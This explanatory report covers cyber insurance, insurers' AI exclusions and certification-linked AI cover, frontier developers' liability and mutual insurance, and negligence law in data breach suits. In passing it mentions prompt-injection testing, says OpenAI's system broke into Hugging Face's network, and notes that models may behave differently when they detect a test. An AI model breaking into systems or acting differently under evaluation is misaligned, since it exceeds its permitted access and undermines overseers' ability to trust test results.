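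A future administration could keep the purchasing process and change what it requires. For example, a later version of GSA's clause could ask for reports from the outside auditors that the signatories of the Joint Commitment have agreed to hire. Signatories would find it awkward to object because they had already promised an audit.

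## Cyber insurance and security controls

Cyber insurance pays some of a company's costs after a computer attack, such as legal fees, repairs and lost income. In October 2012, while the Senate was failing to pass mandatory cybersecurity standards, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) held a workshop on the obstacles to this kind of insurance. DHS hoped that a bigger market would lead companies to protect themselves better. Insurers made some security controls a condition of cover only after a wave of losses eight years later, and they mostly relied on companies' own statements that the controls were in place.

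### What DHS hoped for

The US Department of Homeland Security had fire insurance in mind when it worked on cyber insurance. Finan (2016), who had led that work, told Congress in *The Role of Cyber Insurance in Risk Management* that fire insurers had identified specific safety measures that later became conditions of cover and even of building permits. Finan had hoped that insurers would find the computer security equivalent of sprinklers by learning from claims which controls prevented losses, then charge less to companies that had them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) explain in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that insurers also seemed better placed than regulators to keep up with hackers because they could revise their policies every year.

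*Cybersecurity Insurance Workshop* (2012), a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) report on a meeting of 60 people, reports that insurers had ample data only on breaches of personal information, and no agreed standards for comparing one company's security with another's. Insurers also feared a "cyber hurricane", a single event that would cause more losses than they could pay. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework later helped by providing a shared vocabulary. But underwriters, who decide whom to insure and at what price, told DHS they still didn't know whether companies that used the framework had fewer losses, or which of its controls to require.

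DHS then asked a group of about 10 insurance specialists and 25 security professionals to plan a database where companies could report incidents anonymously. They agreed on 16 kinds of information to collect, including which controls had failed. In December 2020, CISA's *Cybersecurity Insurance* web page still described the database as a subject of discussion.

### From inspections to questionnaires

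Early cyber insurers often looked closely at their customers' security. According to *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* (Majuca, Yurcik and Kesan), the first policies against hackers appeared in 1998, and the insurer Cigna required its customers to buy a security assessment and monitoring. *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods and Wolff, 2024) reports that AIG gave a 25% discount to customers certified by a computer security association. The broker InsureTrust tested its clients' networks and told clients how to rebuild them.

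These insurers knew very little about the risk. Ty Sagalow of AIG recalled that his team set prices for cover against attacks that knock a website offline by comparing the attacks to fires, and that its estimate of how often such attacks would happen was "a complete guess". The cover was very profitable. AIG reportedly sold $100 million of it around the turn of the century and paid out only 11% of that in claims.

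Data breach laws then created a much larger market. In 2002 California became the first US state to require companies to tell people when someone had stolen their personal information, and by 2007 more than half the states had such laws. People who learned of a breach could sue, so companies bought insurance against the lawsuits. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2015 study in which the average breached company spent $1.07 million on legal costs and $170,000 on notifying people. Insurers concentrated on keeping these costs down and offered customers a panel of lawyers and technical specialists to call after a breach.

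The profits attracted more insurers, and Woods and Wolff describe a race to the bottom in which companies bought from those with the shortest questionnaires and the fewest required controls. Finan said that underwriters who had once asked hundreds of detailed questions now usually asked 20 to 25, enough to turn away only the worst-prepared applicants. Most insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security could expect to pay about the same as before.

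### Ransomware and multi-factor authentication

In a ransomware attack, criminals typically lock a company's files and demand money to unlock them. Thieves looking for payment card numbers had mostly attacked large companies, but a ransomware gang can extort money from almost any company that needs its files. The number of claims rose sharply in 2019 and 2020, and insurers had not seen it coming. Figures that Woods and Wolff collected from US regulators show what claims cost four large insurers as a share of their cyber premiums:

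| Insurer | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chubb | 29% | 28% | 61% | 77% | 54% |
| AIG | 36% | 55% | 101% | 131% | 48% |
| Travelers | 23% | 32% | 86% | 73% | 35% |
| CNA | 27% | 33% | 106% | 88% | 27% |

According to *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), insurers doubled or tripled premiums for many customers. They also began to demand specific security controls. *Between a rock and a hard(ening) place* (Mott, Turner and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews and a workshop with 96 people who worked in or with the UK cyber insurance market. Many of them gave similar lists of what insurers now required, which included multi-factor authentication (such as two-factor login), offline backups, regular software updates, restrictions on remote access, and software that detects attacks on individual computers.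 One underwriter said, "We're trying to force those minimum standards to increase."

Insurers based these lists mainly on claims made on their own policies. Participants thought that the UK's Cyber Essentials certificate was too basic or out of date for companies larger than medium-sized. Some insurers were also reluctant to require a foreign standard such as NIST's, because they could lose customers. Insurance therefore made individual controls binding on many companies, but not the published standards that recommend them.

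The 2022 figures fell partly because premiums rose, but claims also seem to have cost less. Multiplying each insurer's percentage by its premiums suggests that the combined cost of claims for these four insurers fell by more than a third between 2021 and 2022. Better controls may have contributed, but insurers were also selling less generous cover and avoiding whole sectors. Brokers told Mott and colleagues that some insurers would not cover schools, hospitals or local councils, even those with good security.

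### Why insurers had so little influence

A company with insurance has less reason to be careful, a problem known as moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists the ways insurers can counter it: charging riskier customers more, making cover conditional on certain safeguards, monitoring customers, and refusing claims from those who break the terms. Trout works for a company that insures AI and is fairly optimistic about these tools, but each worked poorly in cybersecurity.

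To price security accurately, insurers needed to know how much each control reduced losses. Companies did not have to report most kinds of incident, so insurers had little data. Even their own claims files were incomplete, because the lawyers they supplied sometimes kept details of missing safeguards out of the record in case they came up in a lawsuit. The data also went out of date quickly, because hackers changed their methods when companies improved their defences.

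In *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?*, Woods and Moore cite a study of insurers' filings with US regulators, which found that 45% of the pricing formulas did not include security. Where discounts for security existed, they were small. One underwriter told Woods and Moore, "it is not like a 10% discount if you take good logs." Most controls cost far more than a company could save on its premium, so a discount mainly rewarded companies that already had them.

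Few policies required customers to maintain particular controls after buying cover. Brokers, who negotiate for the customer, usually earn a percentage of the premium, so they have more reason to seek broad cover with few conditions than a cheaper policy with strict ones. The payment card industry avoided competition over security requirements by writing one standard for all merchants that take cards. Woods and Moore think that insurers would probably break competition law if they did the same.

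Proper security inspections cost too much for most policies. A security specialist told Mott and colleagues that a reasonable assessment costs at least £15,000, and that most organisations do not pay much more than that for the insurance itself. Insurers can scan a company's systems cheaply from outside, but the results can mislead. One scan rated a company very high risk because of a training network it had deliberately left open. Questionnaires miss other problems. Another company truthfully answered that it had attack-detection software on all its machines, but it had never switched the software from learning mode to blocking mode.

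An insurer can also refuse to pay after an attack, but one that did so often would lose customers, since it sells a promise to pay. In an early case, an insurer denied cover to Cottage Health System, which had allegedly used factory default settings and software too old to receive security updates, despite stating otherwise in its application. According to Woods and Moore, the common view was that Cottage should have negotiated the relevant terms out of its contract.

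Insurers also risk losses that hit many customers at once. In July 2021, an attack on Kaseya, which makes software for managing computers remotely, forced 800 Co-op supermarkets in Sweden to close because their tills would not open. A shop's own passwords and backups offer limited protection when a supplier fails. Insurers responded by limiting how much cover they sold and excluding some large-scale events, such as attacks by foreign governments. These measures protect insurers from ruin but do not make customers more secure.

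### The Travelers lawsuit

A lawsuit in 2022 showed the risk of giving a false answer on an insurance questionnaire. International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, applied to the insurer Travelers that spring and stated that it used MFA for administrators and other users with special access. Travelers knew that hackers had broken into ICS in December 2020 with an administrator's username and password, but ICS said it had since improved its security. Travelers sold ICS a policy that began on 4 April, which Reed Smith (2022) reports was worth $1 million.

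In May ICS suffered another ransomware attack. Its insurer, Travelers, investigated and concluded that the company had used MFA only to protect its firewall, and not on the server or anything else. Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022) reported that in July Travelers asked a federal court to cancel the policy, saying it would not have sold it if it had known how little the company used MFA.

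The two sides settled in August and agreed to treat the policy as void from the start, so ICS lost its cover for every claim under it, including the ransomware attack (Insurance Journal, 2022). Because of the settlement, the court never decided whether the statement was false or how much the missing MFA mattered.

Travelers had a strong case because it had asked about a specific control, not just whether ICS followed a framework such as NIST's. The case against MORSECORP had depended on a whistleblower, but in insurance the customer's own claim gives the insurer a reason to investigate. The insurer can therefore save money by asking everyone a cheap question and paying for an investigation only after an attack. This gives companies a reason to answer honestly, but it doesn't help anyone find a missing control before hackers do.

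### Whether insurance improved security

Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that cyber insurance helps companies pay for incidents and avoid liability but does little to strengthen their security, and they expect much the same of insurance for AI. They make a convincing case that premiums gave companies little reason to improve. However, they do not compare the security of insured companies with that of similar uninsured ones, and insurers can also influence companies by refusing to cover them. A company that needs insurance may install multi-factor authentication to get a policy, even if it would not earn a discount. Tillipman expected that in federal procurement, a scoring advantage would influence companies before a minimum condition did. In cyber insurance, by contrast, discounts achieved little, and companies had more reason to act once insurers required minimum security controls.

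Findings from interviews with people in the industry differ, probably because researchers did the interviews at different times. Woods and Moore interviewed nine underwriters at the Lloyd's of London market while cover was still cheap and plentiful, and found few security obligations in contracts. Many of those underwriters wanted insurance to become scarcer so that they could "start asking tougher questions". Ransomware soon allowed them to do so, and the people Mott and colleagues interviewed described much stricter requirements. Woods, in *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance*, also argues that ransomware created an opportunity for insurers who could price risk accurately and push customers towards better security. Interviews are good evidence of what insurers asked for but weaker evidence of what companies did, especially when the interviewees sell insurance. Insurers also can't impose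 requirements on companies that don't buy cover, and in a 2022 UK government survey only 43% of businesses had any form of cyber insurance.

The insurance broker Marsh McLennan studied whether the required controls work, using its own data. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023) matched customers' claims with their answers to a security questionnaire covering 12 kinds of control. The strongest result was for automated hardening, which applies secure settings to servers and other systems. Companies that used it were nearly six times less likely to have an incident, Reinsurance News reported. Marsh McLennan called this surprising, because insurers had most often recommended MFA, attack-detection software and tighter control of administrator accounts.

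Multi-factor authentication (MFA) helped only if a company used it for all access to critical and sensitive data, including remote and administrator access. Companies that did so were 1.4 times less likely to suffer damage from an attack, according to Cybersecurity Dive. According to Travelers, ICS used MFA on its firewall but not on its server. Such partial use seems to bring little benefit.

These figures have the same selection problem as the studies of workplace safety certificates. A company that uses automated server hardening probably has a better security team in other respects. The companies also answered the questionnaires themselves. A later Marsh McLennan report linked good incident response plans to a 13% lower risk, according to TechIntelPro's *Marsh McLennan* (2025). Since such a plan mostly helps after an attack has begun, some of that difference may reflect the kind of company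 that writes one. Marsh McLennan also sells advice on cyber risk, so it benefits from showing that controls work.

Still, such studies are a start on the research that DHS wanted from insurers in 2012. Slides from NAIC (2024), the national association of US insurance regulators, list several more such studies that compare claims with questionnaires or outside scans.

The UK government's 92% figure for Cyber Essentials implies that certified organisations are about 12 times less likely to make an insurance claim. That is roughly twice the difference Marsh McLennan found for hardening, the most effective control it studied, even though people in the UK market considered the certificate too basic for larger companies. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different companies and outcomes, but it is another reason to think that much of the 92% comes from which organisations choose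 to get certified.

### The controls that spread

Insurers do not seem to have stopped requiring basic controls when premiums later fell, although they had reason to return to the shorter questionnaires and fewer demands of the years before ransomware. In October 2025 Schwarcz and Wolff wrote that many insurers required encryption, firewalls and MFA. Checking was still weak, and many insurers kept relying on questionnaires because closer inspection might upset their clients. There is no good before-and-after count to show whether insurers enforced the requirements less strictly once they were competing for customers again. A company that has already paid for MFA has little reason to remove it, so a few years of strict demands could have a lasting effect even if insurers later relaxed them.

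Insurers were most successful at spreading controls they could ask about in a single question, such as MFA and offline backups. An applicant can say whether it has them without an inspection, and an investigator can check the answer after an attack. Ransomware claims had also given insurers a financial reason to care about these controls. Automated hardening is much harder to cover in one question because it depends on every server's settings and on someone keeping them up to date. This may be why insurers recommended it less often, even though it had the strongest link to fewer incidents in Marsh McLennan's data.

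## Insurance for AI developers and the companies that use their models

A business that uses an AI model can now buy some insurance against the model's mistakes, and at least one insurer sells this cover only to businesses that pass tests against a published standard. The developer of the model can insure only a small fraction of what a serious accident might cost. Insurers therefore put very different pressure on the two groups.

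### AI exclusions

Most business insurance policies do not mention AI. If a policy does not exclude AI losses, the insurer may have to pay for them even though it never priced the risk. Insurers call this silent cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts most of insurers' exposure to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) in this category. But customers cannot rely on silent cover. For example, a cyber policy may cover damage caused by a "user", which might not include an AI agent acting on its own.

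US insurers have begun to close this gap by excluding AI-related damage from corporate policies, for which they generally need approval from state insurance commissioners. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites an April 2026 news report that commissioners had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests for these exclusions. More than 60 insurers filed such requests in 2026. One of them, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a company could lose its cover because the person suing it alleged that it used AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm.

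The 80% figure counts requests, and an insurer with permission to exclude AI might not do so. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to do so. It is therefore unclear how many businesses have lost cover.

An exclusion also differs from the security requirements that cyber insurers introduced after the ransomware losses. A company that lacked multi-factor authentication could install it and get a policy, but a company facing Berkley's exclusion cannot regain cover by testing its AI system. Riedenstein (2025) argues in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* that exclusions will nonetheless push industry towards clearer safety standards, because companies will want to become insurable again. That would require some insurers to sell cover to companies that meet the standards.

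In a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, more than 90% wanted cover for AI risks, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. But insurers struggle to assess these risks because they cannot easily see how a customer uses AI, and past losses are a poor guide to the cost of the next one. CSIS lists losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, for false information from an Air Canada chatbot, to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by Anthropic.

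### Cover tied to a standard

A few specialist insurers sell AI cover. Munich Re pays out if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level, and Armilla covers losses of up to $25 million from failures such as false answers. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven types of policy in June 2026 and later to its intellectual property policy (Recamara, 2026, *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy*). In October, Snape (2026) wrote in *Does AI need its own insurance market?* that dedicated AI policies were becoming more common, but that much of the risk still fell under older kinds of insurance.

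The San Francisco-based Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) ties its insurance most closely to a standard. It covers each customer for up to $50 million, but only if the customer is certified against AIUC-1, the company's own standard for AI agents. The standard draws on NIST's AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, and certification involves thousands of simulated attacks and other difficult situations, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026). Testing continues at least quarterly, whereas a CMMC certificate would generally have lasted three years.

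AIUC-1 adds tests of a product's behaviour to frameworks that mainly concern how a company is run. KPMG (2026) reported that one of its AI products went through more than 900 technical tests. Some checked for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and others for prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads).

On 19 October 2026, AIUC and the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, announced a joint certification. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that they call it the first comprehensive independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. The certification is still being piloted, and a full launch is expected in early 2027, according to Journal of Accountancy. Accounting firms could supply many of the auditors such a scheme needs, which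 matters because a shortage of assessors was one reason the Pentagon suspended outside assessments under CMMC.

AIUC writes the standard, accredits its auditors and sells the insurance. A company that loses money on bad risks has a reason to test customers properly, but a stricter standard may also mean fewer customers. The market is too young to show whether certified agents cause fewer losses. If they do, the selection problem will arise again, because the companies that sought certification may already have been more careful.

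The certified companies include KPMG, the audit software company Fieldguide and the finance software company BlackLine, which announced its certificate in November (Bramwell (2026), in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). None of them is a frontier developer.

### What frontier developers can insure

The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had insurance cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks. Anthropic's copyright settlement was five times that limit, and the company's insurance did not pay for all of it, according to Sellers's *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026). Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that a catastrophe could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

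As in cyber insurance, many customers could make claims at once. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, so one faulty model could lead to thousands of claims. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that arranged OpenAI's cover, said insurers cannot afford a single mistake that turns into "1,000 or 10,000 losses".

OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives, which are insurance companies that a business owns and uses to insure itself. A captive may pass some risk to other insurers, but the developer still pays for the rest of its losses. A captive does not give anyone outside the company a financial reason to check the developer's safety.

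### A worked example

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model causes $100 billion of harm, and a precaution costing $300 million would halve that chance. The numbers are invented, but they show why an expensive precaution can be worthwhile for society and still make no financial sense for a developer or its insurer. The expected saving is 0.5% of whatever each party could lose:

| Party | Most it could lose | Expected saving | Result after paying $300 million |
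|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $100 billion | $500 million | Gains $200 million |
| Developer with $20 billion | $20 billion | $100 million | Loses $200 million |
| Insurer with a $300 million limit | $300 million | $1.5 million | Loses $298.5 million |

The developer is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay all the damages it might owe. If a court ordered it to pay the full $100 billion, it would go bankrupt after paying $20 billion, and the victims would bear the remaining $80 billion. The precaution is financially worthwhile only for a party with at least $60 billion to lose, so the developer has too little at stake to justify taking it.

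The insurer cannot correct this with a discount. Ignoring its other costs, it would need to charge $3 million for the policy without the precaution and $1.5 million with it. No developer would spend $300 million on the precaution to save $1.5 million on its premium.

If an insurer covered the entire $100 billion, the developer would lose nothing in a disaster, so it would no longer have a financial reason to take even a $50 million precaution that halved the risk. Without insurance, it would have taken that precaution to save $100 million. This loss of incentive is called moral hazard. But the insurer would now save $500 million from the original precaution and could make it a condition of cover. Whether the insurance made a disaster less likely would depend on whether the insurer could check that the developer had complied.

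Some developers have far more than $20 billion. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand and roughly $800 billion in computing commitments (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). If a company with $131 billion were certain to pay for the whole disaster, the precaution would be worth its cost. If there were only an even chance that a court would hold the company responsible, its expected saving would drop to $250 million, less than the precaution costs. For a $1 trillion disaster, the precaution would save society an expected $5 billion but the company at most $655 million.

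### Whether pressure on users reaches developers

Some of the pressure on companies that use AI models probably reaches the models' developers. A business seeking an AIUC-1 certificate has good reason to choose a model that resists prompt injection and rarely invents facts, because its own product has to pass the tests. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* (Trout, Dattani and Kvist) describes how smaller AI vendors need insurance to win contracts with large companies, and to get it they must adopt the safeguards insurers require.

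Customers have also persuaded developers to accept some liability. In late 2023 Microsoft promised to cover customers' copyright claims over its AI tools, and within months OpenAI, Adobe and others made similar offers. For most other harms, though, developers' contracts leave the customer to pay. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If a business paid OpenAI $200,000 in that period and lost $10 million when the model failed, it could recover at most $200,000, and an insurer that covered the loss could recover little from OpenAI. Large customers often accept such terms because they have so few developers to choose from.

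Insurers may also decline to cover risks that come from developers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends explicit cover for AI agents, but suggests excluding losses that are currently uninsurable, such as those from failures of "upstream AI model providers". Excluding these losses could make it possible to insure businesses at all, but their insurers would then have no money at stake in the kind of failure that affects thousands of customers at once.

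The largest harms may not involve an insured customer. If someone used a model to build a biological weapon, the victims would probably have no contract with the developer or any business using its models. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI when OpenAI's system broke into its network. So pressure from insured businesses is likely to make models more reliable in ordinary use, but it gives developers little reason to spend money on preventing catastrophes.

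### The dispute over regulation by insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff are as pessimistic about most AI insurance as they are about cyber insurance. They make an exception for risks such as self-driving car crashes, which happen in public and often enough for insurers to learn from them. Many other AI incidents leave no clear trace. If a criminal uses AI to write malware, the victim's insurer may never find out that AI was involved. There is also little agreement on which safeguards work, beyond broad ideas such as audits and red-teaming. They therefore think insurers may require symbolic safeguards that mainly help developers avoid lawsuits. They would start with laws that require companies to report risks and incidents.

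Trout accepts that insurers often fail to reduce harm, and tries to work out when they succeed. His test is whether their efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that insurance encourages. Insurers can help most when a company would otherwise take too little care, for example because it could not pay the damages it might owe, is racing competitors, expects a government bailout or has overconfident founders. They can help less with small risks and product failures, since unhappy customers already push companies to fix those. By this reasoning, the cover now appearing for businesses that use AI is the least needed, and insurance could do most to reduce harm if it covered catastrophes that hurt outsiders.

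How much insurers achieve depends on the customer, the risk, the type of insurer and how much insurers compete. For frontier AI, Trout favours a single specialised insurer that covers a few large developers against catastrophes. It would have no competitors offering shorter questionnaires, and with so few customers it could inspect each one closely. He thinks this is unlikely without a law requiring developers to buy insurance. He says the law should focus on catastrophes and stop developers from relying entirely on captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure.

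Insurers are short of data on AI risks. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests using test results instead of claims records, which would go out of date too quickly. That is sensible for an agent that approves invoices, because an insurer can compare the test results with the agent's later mistakes. Test results are a much less reliable guide to a catastrophe that has never happened, especially if models behave differently when they detect a test. Insurers also struggle to get access to the most powerful models. CSIS quotes the broker Gallagher Re as concluding that restricted releases leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

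Two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove "exaggerated or unwarranted". Existing policies pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to develop, as one did for cyber risks. The growth of AI cover for businesses supports their prediction, but a market can grow without making its customers safer, as the early cyber insurance market did.

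Several of the optimists have a financial interest in the outcome. Trout works for AIUC, which would benefit from a duty to buy AI insurance, though he says in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) that he finished the research before joining and that the company did not fund it. Dattani and Kvist co-founded AIUC, which also led *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. That paper's 37 authors include employees of insurers, brokers, Anthropic and OpenAI. Schwarcz and Wolff are university researchers.

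### The CSIS proposals

CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, makes four proposals:

- NIST would run a database of AI incidents, with anonymous voluntary reports and, if Congress agreed, mandatory reports of severe cases.
- State and federal officials would agree on how broad AI exclusions should be, and insurers would have to state whether each type of policy covers AI.
- Congress would prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic losses that private insurers cannot absorb.
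- Governments would license independent organisations to verify AI systems against measurable standards.

The database has the widest support. Schwarcz and Wolff want mandatory reporting too, and AIUC and its co-authors recommend a voluntary database. A database would help insurers most with common failures, but they could not use it to estimate how often a rare catastrophe will happen.

The licensed verifiers are more controversial. The nonprofit Fathom, which paid for the CSIS research, developed the idea. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that these verifiers would have no money of their own at stake, and proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead. CSIS replies that the state would license the verifiers and could ban their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. That would remove some conflicts of interest, but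 a verifier would still depend on developers for business. An insurer has a better reason to be strict if its share of the possible loss is large enough.

### A mutual insurer for developers

A mutual is an insurance company owned by its customers. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, September 2026) proposes one for frontier developers. The mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool money for safety research. Members could have to pay for another member's carelessness, so they would have a reason to inspect one another. They would also have technical knowledge that ordinary insurers lack.

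Pooling research could help even without large payouts. Suppose the $300 million precaution were a safety technique that five developers could all use, each with $20 billion to lose and facing the same risk. Each would pay $60 million and save an expected $100 million. But members cannot split the cost of every precaution this way. A developer that delays a launch, for example, loses its own sales.

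The main precedent is nuclear power. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 after private insurers refused to cover nuclear plants on their own. Under the system CSIS describes, each operator carries private insurance, all operators contribute to a second layer of cover after a large accident, and the federal government backs both. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes a similar structure for frontier developers, starting with mandatory private insurance. AIUC and its co-authors suggest roughly $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars.

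In the worked example, adding a $30 billion pool funded by other developers to the developer's own $20 billion would put $50 billion at stake. The $300 million precaution would then save the group $250 million. That is still less than the precaution costs, but much closer than the $100 million it would save the developer alone. A federal layer above the pool would compensate more victims, but the government would need its own way to require precautions.

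CSIS points out that nuclear accidents are in one respect easier to insure than AI failures, because the US has only about a hundred commercial reactors, at known sites under one regulator, whereas a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of unrelated businesses. A mutual insurer would have few members to supervise, but it would need a precise definition of an AI catastrophe to avoid disputes like the one between the drug company Merck and its insurers. They fought until January 2024 over whether a policy's war exclusion applied to a loss of about $1.4 billion from a 2017 cyberattack.

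### Whether a mutual could form without a mandate

Mutuals have formed voluntarily before, including among rivals. In 1752 Benjamin Franklin founded one for Philadelphia homeowners that encouraged them to build with brick. Many of the largest US law firms belong to mutuals even though they compete for clients and could buy commercial insurance, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2025). Shipowners' mutuals cover more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. Frontier developers also have reasons to cooperate, because ordinary insurers offer them little cover and a disaster at one company could damage the reputations of all.

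But a developer has much less reason to insure against a catastrophe that would bankrupt it. In the worked example, a policy that paid $80 billion would go entirely to victims, who would still take the developer's own $20 billion. To protect that $20 billion, the developer would need cover for the full $100 billion. At a 1% risk, the fair price of that cover is $1 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is only $200 million, so most of what it paid for would protect other people.

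A careful developer that joined a mutual insurer with its rivals would have to trust them, show them confidential details of its incidents and perhaps pay for their mistakes. It could avoid this by setting up a captive, an insurer that it owns. Shipowners are under more pressure to insure than AI developers are, since nearly all major oil ports turn away ships without liability cover.

Developers might form a voluntary mutual insurer for losses of a few billion dollars, such as copyright settlements, which they could afford but would rather share. They would probably have to be compelled in some way to form one large enough to change decisions about catastrophes. Oxford Law Blogs discusses an alternative to an insurance mandate, in which developers would share liability for damage that one of them caused but could not pay for. They might then create a mutual to insure themselves against damage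 caused by the others.

Governments could also apply some pressure without a new law by requiring the developers they buy from to carry insurance, as Brundage and colleagues propose. The effect would depend heavily on the amount of cover required. If a government required only $300 million, the insurer's expected saving from the precaution in the example would still be just $1.5 million.

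## Security standards in data breach lawsuits and safe harbour laws

In a negligence case, a court can use a voluntary standard to help decide whether a company was careful enough. Data breach lawsuits should be a good test of this, because computer security has detailed standards and breaches are frequent. But most suits end before anyone compares the company's security with a standard. Since 2018, several states have passed laws that give standards a more definite role.

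### How negligence law uses a standard

Suppose a hospital stores patient records without encrypting them, and a thief copies them and takes out loans in a patient's name. To win a negligence case, the patient must prove four things: that the hospital had a duty to protect the records, that it breached this duty by taking less than reasonable care, that reasonable care would have prevented the loss, and that the law compensates that kind of loss. A published standard matters mainly for the second, breach. If the leading security standards all call for encryption, the patient's lawyer can argue that a reasonable hospital would have encrypted its records.

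Judge Learned Hand set out the best-known test of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944 a barge broke loose in New York Harbor, drifted into a tanker whose propeller made a hole in it, and sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had been away for 21 hours and nobody noticed the leak. Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is liable if B < P × L. The court decided that the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, and made the owner bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

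Suppose a data theft would cost the hospital's patients $5 million, and encryption would cut the yearly chance of a theft from 4% to 1%. Encryption would prevent an expected loss of 3% of $5 million, or $150,000 a year. If it costs $60,000 a year, a hospital that goes without it is negligent. A round-the-clock security team costing another $400,000 a year could at most remove the remaining 1% risk, worth $50,000, so a reasonable hospital could do without one. Courts rarely have such exact figures, but a standard can partly substitute for them because the experts who wrote it have already judged that encryption is usually worth its cost.

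An industry's usual practice can still fall short of reasonable care. The Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), also written by Hand, concerned two tugs that lost coal barges in a gale off New Jersey in March 1928. The tugs had no working radios, so they missed a forecast that would have sent a prudent captain into shelter. Most tug companies did not supply radios, but Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must decide what care requires. He did not need to go that far to decide the case because, as he noted, one company already equipped its tugs with radios, a suitable set was cheap, and the industry had no settled custom.

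Courts therefore treat a standard as evidence of reasonable care, but not as proof. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* quotes a 2012 federal decision that advisory guidelines are admissible "while not conclusive". In 2013, a federal appeals court said much the same about formal industry standards in a case about security in a college dormitory. A standard may be out of date, require only what its industry authors were willing to pay for, or not fit the facts of a case.

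Following a standard can also help a company avoid punitive damages, which courts add to punish especially bad conduct. Fryc lists exceptions, including a manufacturer that resisted safer designs to save money and a company that knew of a remaining danger but did not warn people.

### Why most data breach suits end early

The number of data breach lawsuits has risen sharply since 2020. Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure* suggests that the cause may be a California privacy law that lets victims claim $100 to $750 each without proving a financial loss. A breach affecting 100,000 Californians could therefore cost a company between $10 million and $75 million. The law applies only if the company lacked reasonable security, so standards have a clear role. In an ordinary negligence suit, victims face several obstacles before a court considers whether the company's security was reasonable.

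Federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has suffered a concrete injury, a requirement known as standing. Someone whose card number was stolen but never misused may lack standing. In *Remijas v. Neiman Marcus* (2015), an appeals court in Chicago let customers sue over a hack that had exposed about 350,000 cards, although the store knew of fraud on only 9,200 of them. The court reasoned that hackers presumably steal card numbers to use them.

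The Supreme Court was stricter in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). A credit bureau had wrongly labelled 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The court ruled that 6,332 of them could not sue for damages, because the bureau had not sent their reports to any business. Lower courts have since disagreed about whether people can sue when their data has been stolen but not yet misused.

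Many states also bar negligence claims for purely financial losses, on the theory that people should deal with such losses in contracts. In 2018 an appeals court relied partly on this rule when it ruled against a group of banks that had sued Schnuck Markets, a supermarket chain, after hackers took data on about 2.4 million payment cards. The banks had paid to replace cards and refund customers. The court left them with whatever they could recover under the card networks' contracts and did not decide whether the chain's security had been good enough.

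In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court removed this obstacle for some victims. Thieves had stolen Social Security numbers, bank details and other information about 62,000 current and former employees of UPMC, a large hospital group, and used some of it to file false tax returns. The employees said UPMC had required them to provide this information and then failed to encrypt it or protect it with adequate firewalls. Two lower courts had dismissed the case, partly because they thought the legislature should decide whether employers had a duty to protect employees' data.

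The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that an employer that collects sensitive data and stores it on internet-connected computers must take reasonable care to protect it. The rule on financial losses did not apply because this duty did not depend on a contract. *Dittman* binds only Pennsylvania's courts, and it decided only that the employees could sue. UPMC later settled for $2.65 million, so no court ruled on whether its security had been reasonable.

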